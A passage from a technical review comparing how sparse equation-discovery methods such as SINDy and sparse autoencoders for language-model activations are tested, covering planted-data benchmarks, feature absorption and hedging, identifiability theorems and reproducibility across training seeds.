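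With noise, the two columns differ slightly and the ratio is no longer zero. Hauger and colleagues therefore calculate how large the ratio could be if the data were ambiguous, and how small it could be if the data were not. They compare the measured ratio with these two bounds and conclude that the equation is unique, that it is not unique, or that there is too much noise to tell.

In simulations with the two candidates u and uₓ, the check tolerated at least a thousand times less noise when recognising ambiguous linear equations than when recognising unique ones. This is unfortunate, because the main reason to run the check is to detect ambiguous data. It tolerated much less noise in both cases for nonlinear equations, which require the method to calculate more derivatives. The thresholds also depend on quantities that researchers usually have to estimate from the same noisy data. A favourable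 result applies only to the class of equations that the researcher tested.

### Simulating the equation and comparing models

Most programs choose an equation by its error in predicting rates of change. A stricter test is to simulate the equation forward from a measured state and compare the whole path with the data. Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, did this for 70 chaotic systems, starting slightly outside the region where each system normally moves. With 1% noise in the training data, eight of the equations from ordinary SINDy produced no path that stayed bounded or roughly resembled the true motion.

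A short simulation can make an inaccurate equation look good. Väärämäki tested RIMSI, a program that differentiates the data, on chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data. When the noise reached 0.01%, the program's coefficients shrank to about 0.6 times their true size, yet its short-term forecast error fell to its lowest value. The smaller coefficients damped the predicted motion, so the first few steps stayed closer to the true values. In longer simulations, forecasts stayed reasonably accurate for less than 7 time units, compared with about 30 at the lowest noise level.

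An information criterion helps to choose between equations of different lengths by adding a charge for each term to a measure of error. Kaptanoglu and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion with a correction for small samples:

M log(E) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(M − k − 1)

M is the number of data points, E is the total squared error, and k is the number of terms. A lower score is better. The five invented readings of the falling ball show how much the correction can matter.

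| Terms | E | Score without the correction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, v | 0.064 | −9.7 | −3.7 |
| 1, v, v² | 0.018 | −14 | 10 |

Without the correction, the criterion prefers the equation with the false v² term. With it, the true terms win easily.

In 2017, Mangan and colleagues used SINDy to generate a list of plausible equations and simulated each one. They then ranked the equations using information criteria, which measure how well the simulations match the data and penalize longer equations. The ranking can't identify the true equation if every equation on the list is wrong, or if a false equation reproduces the data and is shorter than the true one.

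Klishin and colleagues run a planted test on the equation their method finds. They simulate the equation, add increasing amounts of noise, and find the level at which the method no longer recovers it. They also estimate the noise in the real data from the equation's errors, and reject the equation if the noise exceeds that level. They judged the equations from the longer hare and lynx records this way. An equation that passes may still be false, because a method that tends to select the one-way wave equation will also recover it from simulations of that equation.

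### Integrating instead of differentiating

A program can avoid estimating derivatives by integrating both sides of the equation. For a falling ball with v̇ = a + bv, integrating between two times gives

change in velocity = a × (elapsed time) + b × (change in height)

because the integral of velocity is the change in height. Over one second, an error of 0.02 in one velocity reading changes the estimated average acceleration by 0.02. In the earlier example, where the readings were 0.2 seconds apart, the same error changed the estimate by 0.1.

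The general version, called the weak form, multiplies the equation by a smooth function ψ that is zero at both ends of an interval, and then integrates. Integration by parts gives

∫ v̇ψ dt = −∫ vψ′ dt

so the program has to differentiate only ψ, whose derivative it knows exactly. For waves, it can treat uuₓ in the same way because uuₓ is half the derivative of u². It can't do this for (uₓ)², which is not a derivative of any function of u alone. The basic method must leave such terms out of the library, even if the true law contains one.

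Kaptanoglu and colleagues made the first large comparison of SINDy variants in 2023. They tested 70 systems, all with polynomial equations, and the library contained every true term. Without noise, every variant except the lasso regularly estimated the coefficients to within 1%. With 1% noise, the original thresholding method and a slower, more exhaustive search did best among the variants that differentiate the data. The weak form, which doesn't differentiate the data, estimated the coefficients even better. It had an advantage even without added noise because derivatives calculated from widely spaced readings are inexact.

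The conditions were favourable because Kaptanoglu and colleagues chose the cutoffs using noise-free test recordings, which a real experiment would not provide. They also scored the size of the coefficient errors rather than whether each term was right.

In a 2026 comparison, Väärämäki did check the terms, but for only one equation. On chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data with 0.01% noise, Rudy and colleagues' program, which differentiates the data, returned the three true terms with coefficients 39% to 50% too small, plus two false terms. At 0.1% noise, it also gave one of the true terms the wrong sign. The weak form found exactly the right terms at both noise levels, with coefficient errors of about 0.1%, and it still worked at 10% noise. When the noise was as large as the signal, it returned 12 of the 15 candidate terms.

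The result was different with noise-free data and a large library of 45 candidate terms. Rudy and colleagues' program found only the true terms, while the weak form added ten false ones. None of the false coefficients was larger than about 0.003, so the error would be about 0.3% by Kaptanoglu and colleagues' measure. But the false terms included u⁹ and u⁹uₓ, which grow very quickly outside the range of the data.

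Adding an ensemble to the weak form removed all ten false terms. With 60 candidates, it cut the number of false terms from 32 to 8. The benefit was less consistent when the data were noisy. With a library of 30 candidates and 5% noise, the ensemble returned 17 terms, compared with 7 for a single fit. At 10% noise, the ensemble found exactly the three true terms, while the single fit again returned 7. More noise should not make the task easier, so luck probably played a part.

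Smoothing the data first did not reliably help either. At 10% noise with 15 candidates, it roughly halved how long the weak form's forecasts stayed accurate, but when the noise was as large as the signal, it more than doubled that time.

### Constraints from outside the data

A researcher who already knows something about a system can reject any equation that contradicts that knowledge. For example, if a pendulum conserves energy, its equation can't contain a drag term.

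Machado and Jones (2023) tried this on the Lorenz system in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Side Information (SINDy-SI)*. They used 40 readings per recording and 56 candidates, so least squares had no unique solution. They required that the system stay at rest if it started at the origin, and that no variable's rate of change increase with the variable itself. The table gives the average error in the rates of change on recordings not used for fitting.

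| Method | Lowest noise | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 56,300 | 5,130,000 |
| SINDy | 3,190,000 | 14,900,000 |
| Constraints alone | 822 | 216,000 |
| SINDy with constraints | 2.0 | 115,000 |

The constraints helped a great deal, although the best equation at the highest noise level was still useless. Machado and Jones chose constraints that they knew the true equations satisfied, and they did not report whether the terms were right.

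Their second example shows that an equation can satisfy the constraints and still have the wrong form. The true law for an electrical generator contains the sine of an angle, which their polynomial library lacked. The fitted equation closely matched the early terms of the sine's Taylor series, but its seventh-power coefficient was 0.179 instead of 0.040. At an angle of one full turn, with no rotation at that moment, the true rate of change is 47, but the fitted equation gives about 57,000.

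Units also constrain the candidates, but they exclude few in ordinary SINDy because each fitted coefficient can have whatever units its term needs. They exclude many more if the researcher also limits which constants may appear. For instance, if an acceleration can depend only on velocity and the strength of gravity g, it must be a fixed multiple of g, since no other combination has the right units.

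A known symmetry can sometimes distinguish between equations that fit the data equally well. For example, data on a single soliton fit both the KdV equation and the one-way wave equation. Suppose the researcher also knows that raising the water level by a makes every wave travel faster by 6a, in the units of the KdV equation. This rules out the one-way wave equation, whose waves always travel at speed c. The KdV equation satisfies the constraint because replacing u with u + a in 6uuₓ adds 6auₓ. But knowing that the speed increases by 6a is equivalent to knowing the coefficient of uuₓ, so the researcher has supplied part of the equation.

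Some programs use an entire theory as the constraint. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, which generates formulas from data and then uses an automated theorem prover to check whether they follow from a set of background laws. This check can expose a formula that fits the data without explaining it, but it could also count against a correct formula that the existing theory doesn't cover.

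The table compares the seven tests on the three ways in which an accurate equation can fail.

| Test | Wrong terms | Several equations fit the data | Failure in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted equations | Measures how often a method makes this mistake, but can't check a new result | Only if the benchmark includes ambiguous data | Only for conditions that the benchmark simulates |
| Resampling | Detects terms that depend on a few noisy readings, but not a look-alike that always wins | No | No |
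| Simulation and information criteria | Detects unstable equations and many unnecessary terms | No, if the simulation covers only the same states | Only with data from the new conditions |
| Same terms across experiments | Detects terms peculiar to one experiment, but not errors common to all | Yes, if the experiments visit different states and the right coefficients must match | Only for conditions that the experiments cover |
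| Check before the fit | Warns of look-alikes, but not of missing candidates | Yes, within the chosen class and with little noise | No |
| Outside constraints | Detects terms that violate the constraint | Sometimes | Helps if the constraint still holds there |
| Integral forms | Prevents many errors due to noisy derivatives | No | No |

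## Can a sparse dictionary rebuild activations well and still have the wrong features?

Researchers can test an SAE the way they test an equation discovery program, on data made from a known answer. They choose a set of features, build artificial activations from them, train an SAE on those activations and compare its atoms with the chosen features.

### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The features occurred independently, and every SAE had the correct settings, with 3,200 latents of which about 20 could be active at once.

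They tried TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must also reconstruct the activations on their own. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost nothing. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

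In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

These percentages count every feature equally. The most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can miss nine-tenths of the features and still reconstruct fairly well. But the rarer features it misses may be the ones a researcher is looking for. Each of the most common 8% appears in at least 2.9% of activations, whereas Arabic script, one of Bricken and colleagues' most convincing examples, made up 0.13% of tokens.

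Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be even harder, because real features are correlated. But it might be easier in one respect, because random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions. Their test has 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, so if 20 features of strength 1 are present, the activation typically has a projection above 1 onto about 40 absent ones. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where the overlap between two random directions is about a fifth as large.

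SAEs did better on a benchmark with milder overlaps. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. They treated each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its atom. Their F1 score combines the share of a latent's detections that are right with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best type of SAE scored about 0.88, so SAEs can recover much of what researchers plant. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels scored 0.97.

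In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the SAE with the best reconstruction had poor features. It was a matching pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. When they packed the data's features into fewer dimensions, this SAE's explained variance rose while its learned features got worse.

Their best type was Matryoshka, but when Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka matched the planted features worst of the four types and TopK matched them best. The two teams used different training settings, so neither ranking will necessarily hold under other settings.

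### Absorption

When features are related, the training objective can favour the wrong atoms. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs in which one feature never occurs without the other, such as "the word is 'short'" and "the word starts with S".

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", with the two perpendicular and of length 1. The activation for "short" is f₁ + f₂, and for other words starting with S it is f₁. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct all of these activations perfectly:

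| Atoms | Code for "short" | Active latents | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a sparser code for "short" and the same code for the other words, so training favours it. Its first latent looks like a detector of words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short" because the latent specific to that word has absorbed part of the general one.

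Chanin and colleagues found such a pair in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not respond to "short". A latent specific to that word was active instead. When they asked the model for the word's first letter, switching off the specific latent made the model favour S much less. After they deleted the "starts with S" direction from that latent's atom, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been using the absorbed component.

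They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE tests, gives the example of a latent that responds to 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Researchers who look only at the texts where a latent is active would not notice the missing 5%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists absorption among the failure modes of SAEs, along with disagreement between seeds.

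Zhao and Yu's example is a close parallel from equation discovery. The lasso selected a false variable because that variable could replace parts of two true ones at a lower total penalty, and the atom (f₁ + f₂)/√2 lowers the penalty in the same way. But the lasso could select the false variable only because it was already among the candidates, whereas an SAE can construct the false feature itself.

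### Too few atoms

A dictionary with too few atoms has to leave some features out, much like a library that lacks a true term. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that this also distorts the remaining atoms. In one example, the SAE has a single latent. Feature f₁ occurs alone in 30% of activations and with f₂ in 10%, and f₂ never occurs alone.

If the atom is exactly f₁, the average squared error is 0.1, because the SAE misses f₂ whenever it occurs. Turning the atom 17 degrees towards f₂ lowers the error to 0.07. The atom then matches neither feature exactly, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. A stricter limit on the number of active latents doesn't prevent hedging here, because the latent is active on the same inputs either way. If the two features tend not to occur together, the atom instead includes a negative amount of f₂.

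The same thing happened to de Silva and colleagues' simulated ball, where the fitted constant included the average effect of the missing drag.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and kept training them. If the old atoms contain pieces of features that had no latent, they should change along the directions of the new atoms as the new atoms take over those pieces. The old atoms did change more along these directions than along random ones. The effect was much smaller in larger dictionaries but still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

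Using a larger dictionary to reduce hedging makes absorption worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries increase hedging.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary of the right size can still have the wrong atoms if too few latents may be active at once. Suppose a quarter of activations contain both f₁ and f₂, an eighth contain only f₁, an eighth contain only f₂, and the rest contain neither. If two latents may be active, the true atoms reconstruct everything. If only one may be active, the true atoms give an average squared error of 0.25, because the SAE drops a feature whenever both are present. Turning each atom 32 degrees towards the other feature reduces the error to 0.10.

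*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on 50 planted features, of which 11 were present on average. With 11 active latents, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the mean squared error was 2.73. The true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so anyone who chose between them by reconstruction error would reject the true one. With 18 active latents, some latents were also mixtures, but many were still correct.

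For a language model, nobody knows the right number of active latents in advance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. Mixed atoms tend to share components, and in the planted test this average was lowest at the correct number. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Near that point, the latents were also most useful for classifying text. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100. In some models the average barely changes over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out numbers that are far too low than at finding the best one.

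A SINDy cutoff that deletes true terms has a similar effect, since refitting changes the remaining coefficients to compensate. The remaining terms are still recognisable functions, such as v or x², whereas in an SAE the compensation changes the atoms themselves and therefore what the latents mean.

None of these mechanisms explains why three of the four SAEs failed on equally common features, since those features were independent and the settings were correct. TopK recovered the features from the same kind of data, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK allows fewer alternative dictionaries because it strictly limits how many features can be used to rebuild each activation. But this advantage may be specific to the artificial data, because TopK did not stand out in their experiments on a real language model.

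### SAEs with random parts

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they cannot compare atoms with them and rely on indirect measures instead. Korznikov and colleagues tested three common ones, along with explained variance.

- **Interpretability:** One language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most. Another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.
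- **Sparse probing:** A simple classifier uses the single most informative latent to detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- **Causal editing:** The researchers change latents to alter one fact in the model, for instance so that it places Paris in Japan, while leaving other facts about Paris alone. The score averages success at changing the target and at preserving the rest.

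They then trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. If the measures detect real features, a normal SAE should score much higher than these partly random ones. The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change. The soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The frozen encoder has fixed random weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the atoms.

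The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on Gemma-2-2B.

| | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | not given | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

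The paper's headline comparison uses the best variant for each measure. The soft-frozen decoder has a headline score of 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE, and scores 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing. No single variant matched the trained SAE on all three measures.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction allows an atom to turn about 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting atom. So the atoms can't match the features, but they can still have a large component along them.

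The scores fell slightly when the atoms had to stay closer to their random starting directions. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which lets an atom rotate by at most 18 degrees, explained variance was 0.69, sparse probing 0.64 and causal editing 0.68. Normal training may not move the atoms far at first either. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its atoms were still close to their random starting directions.

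Both decoder variants also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Interpretability and sparse probing depend on when latents are active, so the encoder could learn to detect something meaningful even if the matching atom is wrong. The variant with a frozen encoder tests this more directly, and far fewer of its latents were easy to describe.

The frozen decoder's causal editing score is weaker than it looks, because an edit that changes nothing already scores 0.5. Such an edit gets no credit for changing the target but full credit for preserving the rest. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.49, while the fully trained SAE scored only 0.53.

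Small differences in sparse probing are also hard to interpret. Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) ran this test repeatedly on the same SAE and found that comparing two single runs can't reliably detect a difference below 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. Korznikov and colleagues used three seeds. Across their models, layers and variants, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equally good, since three noisy runs can easily miss a real difference.

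Chanin found two other measures in SAEBench that are worse than noisy, since at some settings their scores fell as an SAE's training progressed. If a poor measure fails to separate trained SAEs from partly random ones, that is weak evidence about whether the trained latents are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues agree, and present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. But the flaws in such measures also weaken earlier arguments that SAEs work because they score well on them.

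### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. In many settings, the latents were about as easy to describe as those from the trained models, although the trained models had a clearer advantage among the smallest models.

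A comparison experiment gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, and interpretability scores fell almost to chance. A randomised network usually keeps some of the regularity in its input, because the same token always starts from the same vector. An SAE can therefore find latents that respond to particular tokens, and such latents are easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, latents in later layers still activated on only one or a few tokens. The SAE latents therefore differed between trained and randomised models in a way that the average interpretability score did not reflect.

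This problem differs from absorption and hedging. A latent that responds to one word in a random network may describe the activations correctly, so its atom need not be wrong. But the fact that the latent is easy to describe does not show that the network had learned something.

### How far the first failure recurs

The first failure of equation discovery also occurs in SAEs. The planted tests show it directly, and in some of them the true dictionary reconstructs the data worse than a false one. For real language models, absorption is the best evidence, because anyone can check whether a word starts with S without knowing the model's true features. The evidence for hedging and for too few active latents is less direct, since it depends on how atoms move or overlap.

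We know much less about how many latents in a typical SAE are wrong. The absorption study covered only first letters, and the experiments with random parts can't provide an estimate because their measures don't compare atoms with true features. SAEs recover many features under some conditions, so we can't assume that most latents are meaningless. But high explained variance is not good evidence that a particular latent is right, and a convincing description of the texts that activate it is not enough either.

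## Do the activations determine which sparse features are found?

A single soliton fits two different wave equations equally well, so data from that wave cannot show which equation is the law. SAEs leave more room for ambiguity because they must infer both the dictionary and the codes from the activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats inferring the dictionary and inferring the codes as separate problems. Even when the dictionary is known, an activation may have several equally sparse codes. Several dictionaries may also reconstruct the full set of activations equally well.

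### One dictionary, two codes

Take four atoms in three dimensions, each of length 1:

a₁ = (1, 0, 1)/√2  and  a₂ = (−1, 0, 1)/√2

a₃ = (0, 1, 1)/√2  and  a₄ = (0, −1, 1)/√2

Both a₁ + a₂ and a₃ + a₄ equal (0, 0, √2), so that activation has two codes, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each reconstructs it perfectly with two active latents of strength 1, so neither a limit on the number of active latents nor a penalty on their strengths favors one code over the other. If the four atoms stood for "French", "law", "German" and "medicine", one encoder could represent a text as French law and another could represent the same text as German medicine.

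With these atoms, an exact tie occurs only if the two active atoms are equally strong, but near ties are common. The activation 1.05a₁ + 0.95a₂ has only one perfect code with two active atoms, but a₃ + a₄ approximates it with an error of just 0.25% of its squared length. SAEs for language models often leave 10% or more of the variation unexplained, so an error this small would give little reason to reject the wrong code.

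The spark condition rules out exact ties. A dictionary satisfies it at sparsity k if no two different codes with at most k active atoms produce the same activation. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition holds when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The four atoms fail at k = 2 because a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄ = 0. Adding this combination changes the code but not the activation, just as adding Scholl and colleagues' function H changes an equation but not its fit.

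The activations need at least 2k dimensions, because 2k atoms in fewer dimensions are always linearly dependent, as four atoms are in three dimensions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition once the activations have that many dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues allowed at most 320 active latents, which requires 640 dimensions, and Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304. However, checking whether a particular large dictionary satisfies the condition is impractical because the problem is NP-hard.

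The restricted isometry property is stricter, and also limits near ties. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k nonzero entries, where D is the dictionary and δ is less than 1. The two codes in the example differ by (1, 1, −1, −1), which has a squared length of 4, while their reconstructions don't differ at all. With δ = 0.5, the reconstructions would have to be at least √2 apart.

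If two codes each reconstruct an activation to within an error e, the property implies that they differ by at most 2e/√(1 − δ). This guarantee is strong when e is tiny, but at an explained variance of 0.85, e is typically about 39% of the activation's distance from the mean. With δ = 0.5, the codes may then differ by up to 1.1 times that distance, so the bound does not rule out two codes with no latents in common.

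Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary can still produce different codes for the same input. They constructed a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but sometimes activates different latents. For k = 2, the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and two more directions in the same plane. Either pair can produce any point in the plane, so one encoder can use the first pair and another can use the second.

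This impossibility theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. The construction puts every atom in the same k dimensions, which would be very strange for a real SAE, and it allows negative strengths, which most SAEs do not. The four-atom example shows that ambiguity can also arise when all strengths are positive. How often it arises in trained SAEs has to be measured.

### When the data determine the dictionary

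Suppose only one feature is active at a time. The activations then lie on lines through the origin, one for each feature. If a dictionary has as many atoms as there are features and can use only one atom at a time, it must have an atom along every line to reconstruct the activations exactly.

If two features are active at a time and their strengths vary, the activations containing f₁ and f₂ spread over one plane, and those containing f₁ and f₃ over another. The two planes meet only along the direction of f₁, so that direction can be identified from the data. If f₁ occurs only with f₂, there is just one plane, and other pairs of directions in it can reconstruct the activations too.

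Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. Suppose the true dictionary has m atoms and satisfies the spark condition at k, and every combination of k atoms appears with random strengths in at least k + 1 activations. Then, with probability 1, any dictionary of m atoms that reconstructs every activation perfectly from at most k atoms is the true one, except possibly for the order and scaling of its atoms.

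For 16 features that occur three at a time, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 activations are enough. For 16,384 features that occur 64 at a time, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, and no data set could contain them all.

Garfinkle and Hillar showed that far fewer combinations can be enough. If 16 features are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid and only features in the same row or column occur together, eight combinations identify every feature, because each row and column have exactly one feature in common. The theorem also allows for noise and a dictionary that is somewhat too large. With four surplus atoms, it still guarantees approximate recovery of 12 of the 16 features. But the proof requires more than 5,000 activations for each of the eight combinations, and this number also becomes astronomical for large dictionaries.

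The rule behind the grid is that the combinations containing a feature must share no other feature. Related features break this rule. In Chanin and colleagues' absorption example, "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the wrong dictionary could reconstruct the data as well as the true one.

Activations with varied combinations of features help determine a dictionary, just as data from varied states help determine an equation. Morina and Holler (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, studied physical models with some parts learned from data. They proved that, with complete and noiseless measurements, the learned model reproduces the true dynamics at the states in the data, while the choice of regularisation (a preference for some solutions over others, such as a penalty on large coefficients) determines its behaviour at other states. Similarly, if two features always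 occur together, the sparsity rule or the random starting weights determine which atoms an SAE learns for them.

A physicist can often collect missing data by starting the system from a new state. An interpretability researcher can collect new text but does not know in advance which features it will activate. Some combinations of features are also impossible, such as "short" without "starts with S".

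### Ambiguous data or imperfect training?

The uniqueness theorems apply to dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly or nearly perfectly, which SAEs trained on language models don't do. More recent theorems apply to SAEs directly but also make specific assumptions about the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes one by Cui and colleagues that requires features to be extremely sparse and no two feature directions to have a positive dot product, and one by Tang and colleagues that uses an approximate loss valid only when features are sufficiently sparse.

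The features an SAE learns can also depend on its random starting weights, so two SAEs trained on the same data may learn different features even when the data determine the dictionary. SINDy's least-squares fits, by contrast, always give the same equation on the same data.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, built artificial activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They used 50,000 samples, which should be ample by Hillar and Sommer's count. They then paired each atom with a true feature. The average cosine similarity between the pairs was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. The data were the same, so the lower score reflects the training method.

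More data doesn't reliably remove the disagreement either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that the best solution is unique and that training finds it. In the paper's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million activations reconstructed nearly as well as a reference SAE trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their features closely matched the reference. With 50 million activations, 29% did.

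### Training the same SAE twice

The usual test is to train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a single latent in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the atoms and once using the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it with the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

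Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well the description predicted when the latent was active. The latent's partner in the other SAE had an unrelated description, and the cosine similarity between the two latents was only 0.10.

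Song and colleagues are more optimistic. On Pythia-160M, they found an average cosine of 0.80 between paired atoms from different TopK SAEs. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose as much as it seems to, because Song and colleagues measured only the atoms, used half as many latents, trained on a different part of the network, and chose the settings that produced the most agreement for each type of SAE. Agreement was also higher for latents that were active more often, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the 33 most frequently active and 0.51 for those active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million.

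A latent found in two SAEs also tends to mean the same thing in both. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how well the descriptions of paired latents matched. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

### Latents that almost always or almost never return

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether a latent recurs once, so estimating how often it recurs takes many more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had such an atom, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

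The next table gives their results for several types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents.

| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

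TopK SAEs became less stable as more latents were active, as expected, because the spark condition is harder to satisfy at larger k. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports almost no stable latents when 256 are active, regardless of how long the SAE trains. The same paper shows that six statistics from a single training run, including how closely other atoms crowd around a given atom, help predict which latents will recur. They ranked a recurring latent above a non-recurring one about 87% of the time.

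The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found SAEs trained with an L1 penalty more reproducible than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Song and colleagues attribute the poor result for the L1 penalty to a large number of rarely active latents, so the choice of settings may explain part of the disagreement.

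As Gerasimov and colleagues trained the main TopK SAE on more data, up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable latents mattered less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

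As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting latents were stable across seeds, though many still had convincing descriptions. Comparing latents across seeds can therefore reveal a problem that the interpretability scores in Heap and colleagues' study did not reveal.

### Different atoms in the same subspace

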